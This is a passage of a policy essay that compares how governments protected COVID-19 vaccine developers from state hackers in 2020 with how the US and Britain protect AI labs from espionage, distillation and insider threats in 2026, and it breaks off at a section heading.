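The alleged theft was in February, before the Defense Digital Service and the NSA began protecting vaccine research, so it doesn't show that their work failed. The long secrecy around the case is more telling, because other cases from 2020 may still be under seal. Prosecutors indicted Xu in 2023, Columbia Gorge News reported, but did not unseal the charges until 2025, more than five years after the alleged theft. Xu also allegedly kept hacking until June 2021, nearly a year after the United States publicly charged Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi with similar crimes. This is one more reason to doubt that public charges deterred anyone.

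Microsoft said that Russian and North Korean attempts were "mostly" unsuccessful, which implies that a few succeeded. Fortune reported that most of the targets were researching vaccines and treatments in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States, but Microsoft did not name the targets.

The best-known claim of theft has little public evidence behind it. In October 2021 the Sun, a British tabloid, reported that Russian spies had stolen the "blueprint" of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine and used it to help create Sputnik V, Russia's vaccine. Russia strenuously denied this (Meyer, 2021, *Russia furiously denies stealing AstraZeneca 'blueprint' to make Sputnik V COVID-19 vaccine*). Damian Hinds, a British minister, would neither confirm nor deny the story (Taylor, *Minister refuses to deny whether Russian spies 'stole' Oxford vaccine blueprint*).

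The Daily Express later apologised for an article on the alleged Russian theft of AstraZeneca's vaccine blueprints. Russian media presented the apology as a denial that spies had taken anything, but The Insider's *Russian media claim British newspaper has denied Russian spies swiped AstraZeneca's blueprints* disputed that reading. Even if the Sun was right about the theft, its sources said a foreign agent took the data in person, which better network security might not have stopped.

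If a hacker did steal a manufacturing process in 2020, most of the people who knew would have had good reasons to say nothing. An agency that found out by spying on the thieves could not have announced the theft without revealing how it knew. The company might have worried about its share price. *Hackers in SolarWinds breach stole data on US sanctions policy, intelligence probes* (Menn and Bing, 2021) reports that some publicly traded companies were so reluctant to explain how the SolarWinds hack had affected them that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, began a broad inquiry. If Fauci was right to doubt the value of secrecy, a hidden theft would be less serious, but just as likely.

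### SolarWinds

Russian intelligence had access to the networks of some US agencies while those agencies were helping vaccine developers keep it out. The hackers had put malicious code into updates for SolarWinds' Orion software, which gave them a way into the network of any customer that installed the updates.

Nearly 18,000 organisations received the malicious version of SolarWinds' software, but the hackers went further into far fewer of them, according to Wales (2021) in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*. Once inside, they abused the systems that check users' identities to read email stored in Microsoft's cloud. They got into nine federal agencies. Wales (2021) told senators in *Prevention, Response, and Recovery* that the campaign had begun by September 2019 at the latest and that the government learned of it only in December 2020.

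According to KFF Health News' *National Institutes of Health Among Agencies Hacked In Cyberattack*, the victims included two organisations that mattered to the vaccine effort, the National Institutes of Health (the government's medical research agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (which includes CISA). Suderman (2021) reported in *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails* that the hackers got into the email accounts of the department's acting head, Chad Wolf, and of cybersecurity staff whose jobs included hunting for foreign threats. CISA's detection system for federal networks, Einstein, missed the intrusion, and a private security company found it instead.

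People involved in the investigation told Menn and Bing that the hackers obtained information about America's response to COVID-19. It is unclear whether any of it concerned vaccines. The hackers also learned about counter-intelligence investigations into Russia. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, said that an attacker in their position would want to find out what the defenders knew, to avoid detection.

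Krebs's point is the most troubling for the vaccine companies. If a threat hunter's emails mentioned a Russian server the government had discovered, the hackers could have abandoned the server before any company received the warning. No public evidence shows that this happened with a warning about vaccine research, but nobody has publicly ruled it out.

The hack also exposed a gap in the NSA's surveillance. The hackers ran part of the operation through American hosting services, including Amazon's and GoDaddy's, and the law limits how far US intelligence agencies can monitor computers inside the country. An attacker who probed a vaccine company from a rented server in Virginia might therefore have escaped the NSA's notice, even if the agency's foreign intelligence was good.

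CISA's task force told The Verge that the SolarWinds hack had no major effect on vaccine development or distribution. According to Wales, the hackers' main aim with many victims appeared to be reading sensitive but unclassified messages. But WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* reports that they had been inside American networks for nine months, and that it was unclear whether they had also planted something destructive for later use. The government had not kept itself safe from Russian intelligence, so it is hard to argue that its help made companies safe.

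### Why the published figures do not settle the question

The figures that Wales gave the Senate in December 2020 count enrolments, warnings and assessments, so they measure CISA's activity. A measure of harm prevented might show how many days companies took to fix a serious flaw before and after they joined Cyber Hygiene, or how many of the four advance warnings led someone to find an intruder.

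Some of this data would have been fairly easy to collect. Cyber Hygiene repeatedly scans the same computers, so CISA could have recorded how long each flaw stayed open. Britain's NCSC did publish one such result, a steep fall in forged emails at one university, but it doesn't show whether those emails would have fooled anyone.

There was also no comparison group, because every prime had signed up for both Cyber Hygiene and Overwatch. Officials could hardly have created one by withholding warnings from a company such as Moderna. Comparing the important organisations that enrolled with those that did not would be misleading, because companies that accept a free scan may already take security more seriously. The bias could also go the other way, because CISA gave the most help to the most obvious targets, which may have suffered more attacks than the rest even if the protection worked well.

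A single good outcome proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose hackers had a 10% chance of seriously delaying the vaccines if governments did nothing, and that the protection either cut this to 5% or had no effect. The chance of no serious delay would then be 95% if the protection worked and 90% if it didn't. Someone who started out thinking these two possibilities equally likely would, after seeing no serious delay, be only about 51% sure that the protection had helped.

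### Other explanations for the good outcome

The simplest alternative explanation is that the most skilled hackers did not want to stop the vaccines. Spies who break a production line are likely to lose the access they could have used to keep quietly reading the company's files. The activity CISA could see in 2020 was espionage. Keith Alexander, the former NSA director, told CyberScoop that foreign governments might be less inclined to disrupt manufacturing than to tamper with data, because the political consequences could be worse. If he was right, much of the protection against sabotage by states guarded against something unlikely to happen. This explanation does not apply to ransomware gangs, who make their money from disruption.

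The largest companies could also defend themselves fairly well. Pfizer and Moderna had their own security experts, and Moderna told CyberScoop that it also used outside support services. A security chief in the health industry told Fortune that state hackers were trying to get in "every single minute of every single day". Many of those attempts must have been crude. Still, CISA issued only four advance warnings, so the companies must have stopped nearly everything else with their ordinary defences.

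Governments had also backed several vaccines at once, mainly because vaccines often fail in trials. The United States backed six, and by January 2022 three were available there, according to GAO. This also protected the public against hackers, because if an attack had halted one vaccine for a month, the others would have made up some of the loss.

None of these explanations rules out that the agencies helped. They probably helped most at important but badly defended organisations, such as the small suppliers CISA found in 2020. Their help may also have mattered at Oxford, which by its own account had a narrow escape. A company like Pfizer probably benefited less, and mostly from intelligence it could not have bought.

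### The missing audit

An independent auditor with access to the companies could have answered some of these questions, but it is unclear whether one tried. The GAO's February 2021 report on Operation Warp Speed dealt with vaccine development and manufacturing problems, and its January 2022 report dealt with handing the programme's work to the health department.

According to the 2022 report, officials were preparing a review to learn from the experience. It would gather the views of their own staff but leave out the vaccine companies, and GAO recommended that they collect outside views too. Leaving out the companies matters for security because only they knew which warnings had arrived in time and which had been useless. GAO itself had questioned all six vaccine developers in mid-2021 about developing, making and distributing the vaccines.

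The closest inspector general audit is the DoD's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), which examined universities and other contractors that did military research rather than vaccine suppliers. Nearly half of the ten it checked had security weaknesses, such as poorly protected removable storage devices, according to Nextgov's *Defense researchers lack consistent cybersecurity safeguards, IG finds* (2022). An external scan like Cyber Hygiene would not have found those devices. A similar audit of ten vaccine suppliers might have been more informative than all the enrolment figures.

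### What outlasted the emergency

The American arrangements, including Overwatch, were mostly temporary. GAO found that the health department had no strategy for getting the staff it needed to take over the Pentagon's share of the wider vaccine programme. The department disagreed with GAO's resulting recommendation.

Congress gave CISA money and powers that lasted longer, but they were mainly for defending the government itself. A 2021 stimulus law provided $650 million to strengthen the agency's work, Suderman reported. Congress had also authorised CISA to hunt continuously for intruders on civilian federal networks, which Wales said would help it find attacks like SolarWinds sooner. Neither measure recreated Overwatch for drug companies. Beau Woods, the CISA adviser, hoped the agency's new contacts in healthcare would last, and told The Verge that its work on small suppliers could be a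 model for other projects.

Britain had less to dismantle, because the NCSC was a permanent agency that had extended its existing services to more organisations. In April 2024 its staff were still briefing Oxford's vaccine researchers on current threats and how to protect their data, according to the university. Ministers and intelligence officials had also recently briefed the heads of Britain's leading research universities about hostile states. These relationships lasted better than the free tools, several of which the NCSC later decided to restrict or retire.

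## What protection do governments give AI developers now?

In late 2026 the US government helps AI developers mainly by warning them about foreign threats and investigating crimes against them. The NSA also says it is working with them against foreign spies, but it has given so few details that it is hard to tell whether developers get anything like the scanning and intelligence searches that vaccine companies got in 2020. Most of the AI security measures the White House announced during the year protect other organizations, such as hospitals and banks, from software flaws that AI can find. Developers themselves do much of the work of keeping spies out, often with former government employees on staff.

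Several former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that current protection for AI companies was not enough. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that they wanted the intelligence agencies to spend more on it. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said foreign spies now had a broader range of targets, especially private companies.

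These witnesses had left government, so they may not have known about the agencies' latest secret work. But Defense One also described a gap that anyone could check. Recent executive orders on quantum computing directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to better protect quantum research from foreign spying. The White House had also directed national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI, as it had for quantum research.

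### Protecting AI developers and protecting everyone else

"AI security" can mean protecting AI companies from thieves or protecting everyone else from what AI can do. Announcements in 2026 often covered both, which makes it easy to overestimate how much protection developers get. The table sorts the main American measures by whom they mostly protect.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Whom it mostly protects |
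|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination group | Announced July 2026 | Shares and helps fix software flaws that AI has found | Essential services and other software users |
| Model-testing framework | Ordered June 2026 | Measures how well AI models can hack | Government and critical infrastructure |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Commits companies to controls and audits of their models | The public |
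| Distillation advisory | Published September 2026 | Warns that Chinese companies are copying models' abilities | AI developers |
| AI information-sharing centre | A draft memo in February 2026 | Would pass on warnings about AI-related threats | Infrastructure operators and AI developers |
| NSA collaboration | Confirmed 8 December 2026 | Aims to defend labs against foreign spies, by undisclosed means | AI developers |

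The first two measures come from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". That fits AI developers well, but none of the order's detailed instructions requires an agency to defend them. Trump told officials to strengthen the government's own networks and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. He also told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Breaking into an AI lab without using AI is still a crime, but the order does not make prosecuting it a priority.

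The coordination group exists because AI models have become good at finding flaws in software. If a lab's model finds a flaw in a program that many hospitals use, someone has to confirm it is real, get a fix written and make sure the hospitals install it before criminals find the same flaw. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that AI developers and providers of essential services will share what they find and avoid duplicating each other's work. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, did not say which developers were taking part.

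AI developers benefit from this too, since they use much of the same software as everyone else. When a VPN maker fixes a flaw, AI developers become a little safer, and so do hospitals. However, AI developers take part mainly by supplying information, whereas the drug companies in 2020 received it.

Under the model-testing framework, developers can let the government examine some of their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency has a key role in the testing, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. A lab that joins will be in regular contact with the NSA, which might make it easier for the agency to warn the lab about spies. The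 tests measure what a model could do to other people's computers, but not whether anyone could steal the model.

Testing also creates a new risk for the developer, because the government will hold information about an unreleased model. The order therefore requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against untrustworthy insiders. Vaccine companies had good reason to care about such protections after the breach at the European Medicines Agency.

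The accord of 29 September has the least to do with defending labs. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with Trump that firms should monitor their models, have outsiders audit their controls and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Those promises concern harm caused by the companies' models, such as hacking into other people's systems.

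### Inform

The government's most detailed public warning to AI developers is about distillation. In distillation, a company sends another developer's model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can also learn how to reach them. The company may gain many of the abilities that the original developer spent a great deal of money to build, without ever getting the original model's weights.

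In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They accepted that distillation is generally a legitimate research technique, but objected to companies using it secretly to copy restricted abilities, in breach of the developers' terms of use.

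American labs restrict access from China, so the companies got access by other routes. Some bought it through proxies called "transfer stations", which made it hard to trace the real user. Others went through cloud providers, or through aggregators, which resell access to several models and automatically hide details about their customers. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a lab blocked one route, automated systems moved the requests to another.

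The agencies recommended that developers do three things:

1. Look for suspicious patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately uses as much as its subscription allows.
2. Subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
3. Compare what they see with other developers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

A lab may need to compare records with other companies to detect coordinated use. Suppose a Chinese company sends 300,000 questions a day through 3,000 accounts, divided equally among three American labs. Each lab gets 100 questions a day from each of 1,000 accounts, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. But if the labs and the reseller that set up the accounts compared records, they might discover that one buyer had paid for all 3,000.

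Changing the answers is harder to do well. If a lab wrongly identifies an honest customer as a distiller, that customer will get deliberately worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also said the Chinese companies have sophisticated ways to check the quality of the answers they receive, so the companies might notice the change.

At least some of the dates in the advisory are probably wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month later. This is a small problem in a long list and does not undermine the general accusation, but a developer deciding whether to cut off a large customer would want to see the evidence behind the agencies' summary.

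It is also unclear how much of the advisory was new to the largest labs. They can see every request their models receive, which the NSA normally can't, and Defense One reported in July that major American AI companies had already accused Chinese firms of distillation. The agencies could add intelligence about who was behind the accounts and what the Chinese government knew. Smaller developers and resellers, which may have no one looking for distillation, probably learned more. In that respect the advisory resembles the July 2020 advisory on APT29, which was most useful to companies that no agency had phoned.

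The 2020 advisory helped companies look for intruders in their networks. Someone who distills a model by training another on its outputs may never break into anything. A lab that follows all the advice about spotting distillers' suspicious accounts could therefore still lose its model weights to a hacker or a dishonest employee.

The government has also planned a permanent way to pass on warnings. Trump's AI Action Plan of summer 2025 called for an information-sharing centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Existing centres, usually called ISACs, each serve an industry such as water, finance or healthcare, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first for a technology.

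The centre was still at an early stage in February 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said that a draft memo was moving through government and that officials were considering several options, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He did not know when the centre would open. Officials still had to work out how to divide the leadership between government and industry and how to avoid duplicating companies' existing work. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI were still urging developers to "establish" intelligence sharing across organisations, which suggests that any existing sharing was inadequate.

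Even once it exists, the centre may not mainly serve AI developers. The Action Plan described its purpose as sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to use it to exchange information about threats and to brief the government, which could then alert other businesses to new threats such as more convincing phishing emails. Those alerts would be useful to a water company, but a lab would get more from the centre if its rivals also reported attempts to break into their networks or recruit their staff.

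### Harden and monitor

On 8 December 2026 the NSA confirmed that it was working with AI labs to defend them against foreign intelligence services, which it said "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said the collaboration was also meant to advance research that improves national security.

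The statement matters because the NSA may learn that a lab is a target before anyone sends the first phishing email. Its mention of "people" suggests that the NSA thinks foreign services are trying to recruit, deceive or pressure employees as well as hack into computers.

The NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms, but it did not name the labs or say what services it gives them. "Collaborating" could mean a briefing every few months, or it could mean that analysts regularly search the agency's intelligence for each lab's name and internet addresses, as Overwatch did for vaccine companies. It could also mean something more intrusive, such as sensors on a lab's network. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reports that the agency did not immediately reply to a request for further comment.

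The timing is another reason to read the statement cautiously. The NSA was responding to reports that it had pressed labs to pause research on encryption, and it wanted to show that it was not slowing them down. That gave it an obvious reason to emphasise how much it helps them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had made such a request. The help may be real, but the statement is weak evidence of how much there is.

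In 2020 the public also learned little at first about the protection of vaccine companies. About seven months after Operation Warp Speed began, Brandon Wales gave the Senate his figures on scans, warnings and investigations. Similar figures for the AI labs would be more informative than the NSA's statement, even if they had the same weaknesses as Wales's. They might include how many labs had signed up for external scans, how many had received a warning based on secret intelligence, and how many employees had clearances to hear the details.

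CISA, which did most of the hardening in 2020, has since shrunk. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, after Trump returned to office. In August several House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work, saying that little was known about how the agency had replaced the knowledge it lost.

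CISA is rebuilding its workforce. Andersen, now its acting director, planned to hire 300 people, less than a third of the number who left. By September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. These are probably the most useful people for a lab that needs help, since regional staff can get to know a company before anything goes wrong. In October CISA also scheduled a year-long review of its capabilities, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. The services available to labs might therefore change during 2027.

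A staff shortage would affect some of the 2020 services more than others. An automatic scan like Cyber Hygiene takes little work to extend to another company, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Reviewing a lab's network design in detail or investigating a break-in takes experts' time. If CISA had to choose between a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars and a small-town water company, it could reasonably decide that the lab can pay for its own experts.

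It is also unclear whether AI labs are eligible, because AI is not one of the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors. Information technology is, so a lab could make a good case that it already qualifies. The government could remove the doubt by stating clearly that labs qualify.

### Respond

The best public example of the government responding to an incident at an AI lab involved a hidden recording device rather than hacking. OpenAI found the device in its executive conference room in October 2026. The company said an employee had planted it a few days earlier and that the FBI had "moved quickly to make an arrest", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI dismissed the employee.

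The suspect is a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in 2025, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that the company used the conference room for confidential discussions about its research, product plans and business opportunities. Someone listening in might learn which research ideas had worked and which had failed without copying any files.

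The Justice Department alleged that the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Such contact would not prove that the Saudi government had sent him, and prosecutors still have to prove their case in court. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the engineer had allegedly tried to capture conversations about the company's most advanced technology.

If the allegations are true, the case shows how the company and the government divided the work. OpenAI found the device, and the FBI made an arrest, which OpenAI could not do. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a government warning led to the discovery. CISA's scans would not have helped, because they cannot find a microphone in a meeting room, and an advisory about Chinese companies would not have pointed to a Saudi employee.

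Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Only the companies can impose most of these controls. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign service has approached an engineer, but the company decides which rooms, files and computers the engineer can use.

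### Britain

A British AI developer would probably turn first to the NCSC, which could brief it on foreign hackers much as the agency briefed Oxford's vaccine researchers. But the NCSC offers fewer free tools than it did in 2020, since it has largely closed Protective DNS to private organisations and decided to retire Web Check and Mail Check. A large AI company can buy similar products, so these changes should matter little to it, but they matter more to a start-up that has just trained a valuable model and employs one IT manager.

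The NCSC offers written advice for free. In November 2023, it published guidelines with CISA and agencies from other countries on how to build AI systems securely. The guidelines cover a system's whole life, from design to everyday operation, and include advice on protecting the model itself. As with the guidance the NCSC gave more than 80 companies during the pandemic, developers have to put the advice into practice themselves.

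Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models, for example to see whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also looks for ways around the safeguards that developers build into their models. Developers can use the results to fix those safeguards, so the institute helps them mainly by making their products less dangerous to others, rather than by protecting the companies from hackers. A British lab would have to rely on GCHQ or MI5 to learn that a foreign intelligence service was planning to steal its weights.

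### What the companies do for themselves

AI companies have hired many of the people who used to do counterintelligence for governments. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 employees for this work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. Reuters compiled the figures using data from Revelio Labs, which tracks the workforce. They count new employees, so they don't show the size or skill of each company's counterintelligence team. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

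Some of the recruits are very senior. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA while it was helping to protect vaccine developers, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. They know how intelligence agencies work and whom to call. But people who leave government normally lose access to current secret intelligence, so a lab that hires them still needs the NSA to tell it what foreign services are doing now.

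Governments may also be losing people they need. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security company, told Reuters that there were not enough experienced people to meet the demand. CISA is trying to rebuild in the same job market, and it cannot offer half a million dollars. An expert who leaves an agency for a lab makes that company safer but leaves the agency with fewer people to help everyone else.

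The companies put much of their effort into limiting what their own staff can see. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and it separates private meeting rooms from public ones, according to a Financial Times report described in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Meta's most advanced AI group has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its employees. These barriers may make it harder for researchers to build on each other's work.

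The labs also have to watch whom they hire. Anthropic said in a filing before its stock market listing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. This pressure is harder to deal with than false identities, because an honest employee who passes a background check may have family in a country whose government can threaten them.

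Spies may approach executives as well. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach might begin at a conference or on a dating app and would rarely start with a request for secrets. Warning signs include repeated questions about sensitive business and a relationship that develops unusually fast. He said companies should teach executives to recognise manipulation and give colleagues a way to step in if the boss will not listen. In 2020 the FBI advised some companies and universities about such threats, and it could do the same for the labs at little cost.

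Companies can exchange warnings without waiting for the government's planned centre. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards. It also covers threats of unauthorised access to models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

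The part about threats comes closest to what CISA did for vaccine companies when it passed technical details of an incident at one company to the others. If hackers attacked Anthropic, it could give the other members the address of the hackers' server, and they could search their own records for it. The forum has not published figures on how often members share such details.

The agreement also has limits that a government could help with. It covers only the forum's members, so it may leave out some of the resellers and proxies that distillers use. The forum has no spies and cannot get a warrant for a server's records. Competitors may also hold back the most useful details, because a report of a break-in can reveal what a company was working on or embarrass it with customers. In 2020 CISA could pass on a file signature without naming the victim, but this would be much harder for a small group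 of rivals who know each other well.

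## How far does the vaccine case resemble the AI case?

The two cases are most alike in that a few private organisations hold research that foreign intelligence services want, and no company has the resources of such a service. They differ most in what a thief gains, because someone who copies an AI model can start using it almost at once, while someone who stole a vaccine recipe still needed a factory. The help governments gave vaccine developers in 2020 would still be useful to an AI developer, but it would fall well short of stopping a state's best hackers.

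### A few companies in a hurry

There are fewer major AI developers than there were large vaccine companies, which strengthens the vaccine case as a precedent. The original American priority list had about 30 large vaccine companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress by the forum's director). A few important developers are outside the forum, but an agency could still assign a named contact to each lab, as CISA did for some vaccine companies.

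Both industries also move fast. Bryan Ware of CISA told CyberScoop that because Operation Warp Speed was moving so quickly, his team was already trying to reduce the risks it expected the following year. The same approach makes sense for AI, where some security measures take years to put in place.

But the need for speed gave vaccine companies a reason to be secure, since a hack that delayed a vaccine would have cost its maker a great deal of money. A spy can copy an AI model without delaying the company that made it, whereas rebuilding the company's systems to keep the spy out does cause delay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who suspected that the company's leaders tolerated weak security because better security might have made them fall behind in the race. The researcher stressed that this was a guess.

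The companies describe a similar problem in more careful language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. That is understandable for one company, but if every developer followed the same rule, none would have to improve first. The vaccine case is therefore a weaker precedent for AI, because protecting an AI lab properly may mean asking it to slow down.

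### Obscure suppliers

AI developers depend on little-known companies, as vaccine makers did. Harris and Harris report that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, advised any developer defending itself against major criminal groups to secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

AI labs face a somewhat different danger from their suppliers. Josh Corman's team at CISA looked for suppliers whose loss could stop a vaccine, but an AI lab also has to worry about suppliers that could give intruders a way into its systems. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through a third-party contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

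Corman's ranking would probably have missed that contractor, because a contractor may be easy to replace and still have a working password. A ranking for AI would also have to account for which suppliers can log in to a lab's systems and whose software runs on the computers that hold the weights. With that change, CISA's method is one of the parts of the 2020 defense effort most worth copying.

### Attackers that no company can match

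Keith Alexander, the former NSA director, argued for government help on the grounds that a nation-state wins "every time". RAND's narrower conclusion about AI was that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not yet protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

Unlike Alexander, RAND also distinguished between states' most elaborate operations and their ordinary ones. Even the most advanced states rarely carry out the elaborate kind, which need a dedicated team and tools built for one target. Ordinary operations are much more common, and good defences can stop most of them. In 2020, for instance, the Russian group APT29 got into networks through flaws that software makers had already fixed. Alexander's "every time" is close to true only for the few targets a state wants most.

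A leading AI lab is probably one of those targets, so his argument for government help is stronger for such a lab now than it was for most vaccine companies. For the same reason, the amount of help that seemed sufficient in 2020 may not be enough for AI.

It is unclear how often states have already stolen from AI labs. Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists, say that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They also say lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing model weights. Outsiders can't check these claims because most of the sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris were arguing for much tighter security. RAND found at least one public case, and arguably two, of a leading model irreversibly leaking. But national security experts told RAND that the public never learns about the vast majority of the most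 sophisticated state attacks. As with the vaccines, a lack of public cases of state theft is weak evidence that nothing has been stolen.

### What a thief gains

Alexander and Anthony Fauci disagreed in 2020 about whether vaccine secrets were worth protecting. Fauci saw little harm in hackers reading trial results that a journal was about to print. Alexander was willing to share the results and the vaccine, but not the know-how behind it. He argued on economic grounds, telling CyberScoop that foreign hackers were stealing America's future wealth. He wanted companies to defend themselves together, with the government's help.

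Fauci's argument applies to some of what AI developers produce. For example, they publish their models' test scores, so a spy gains little by seeing them a week early. Alexander's argument applies to training methods, which are the AI equivalent of knowing how to make a vaccine. Neither argument quite covers a model's weights. Alexander was happy to share the vaccine because a country that receives a million doses still can't make more, but a country that receives a model's weights can make as many copies as it likes.

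The weights also cost far less to use than to create. RAND reported in 2024 that training GPT-4 had cost about $78 million, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 11 trillion words of output. A thief would still need suitable computers and some knowledge of the model's design, but RAND thought the thief might be able to work out the design from the weights.

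Stolen training methods are more like a stolen vaccine process. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that a method is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply it. But a thief with all three can use the method to improve one model after another, so it may be worth more than any single set of weights. Methods are also harder to protect than weights. Experts told the researchers that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

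Theft would also affect the public differently. If a country had stolen a vaccine recipe and managed to use it, the company would have lost money, but more people might have been vaccinated. Once an AI model is stolen, its developer can't monitor how the stolen copy is used or cut off a dangerous user. Anthropic's policy covers future models that could help a well-funded team create new biological or chemical weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Because a single theft could do much more harm, governments have a stronger reason to protect AI labs than they had to protect vaccine companies, and the vaccine precedent is a weaker guide to how much protection is enough.

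AI defenders have one advantage because the weights of a leading model take up so much storage. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, and the lab installs hardware that limits data leaving the system to 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights out would take more than seven months, while a five-megabyte document describing how to make a vaccine would take 50 seconds. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would work without getting in the way of legitimate use, but the limits would have been almost useless for protecting vaccine research.

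### A threat with no end date

The vaccine developers' secrets lost much of their value within about a year, as regulators authorised the vaccines and scientists published the trial results. The US government could therefore protect those secrets with temporary services, daily meetings and staff hired under emergency powers. An individual AI model also loses value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months. But AI labs keep making new models, so spies have a reason to keep coming back.

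Britain's reliance on a permanent agency, the NCSC, is a better model for AI than the American emergency programme, since few agencies could keep up such an effort for ten years.

A long-lasting threat also justifies security measures that would have taken too long in 2020. Nobody could have designed and built a new high-security laboratory for Moderna before its vaccine was ready, but an AI company can plan a more secure data centre now for the models it expects to train in a few years. Harris and Harris argue that companies have to plan this early because they can't simply add this kind of security at the end.

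### People who already have access

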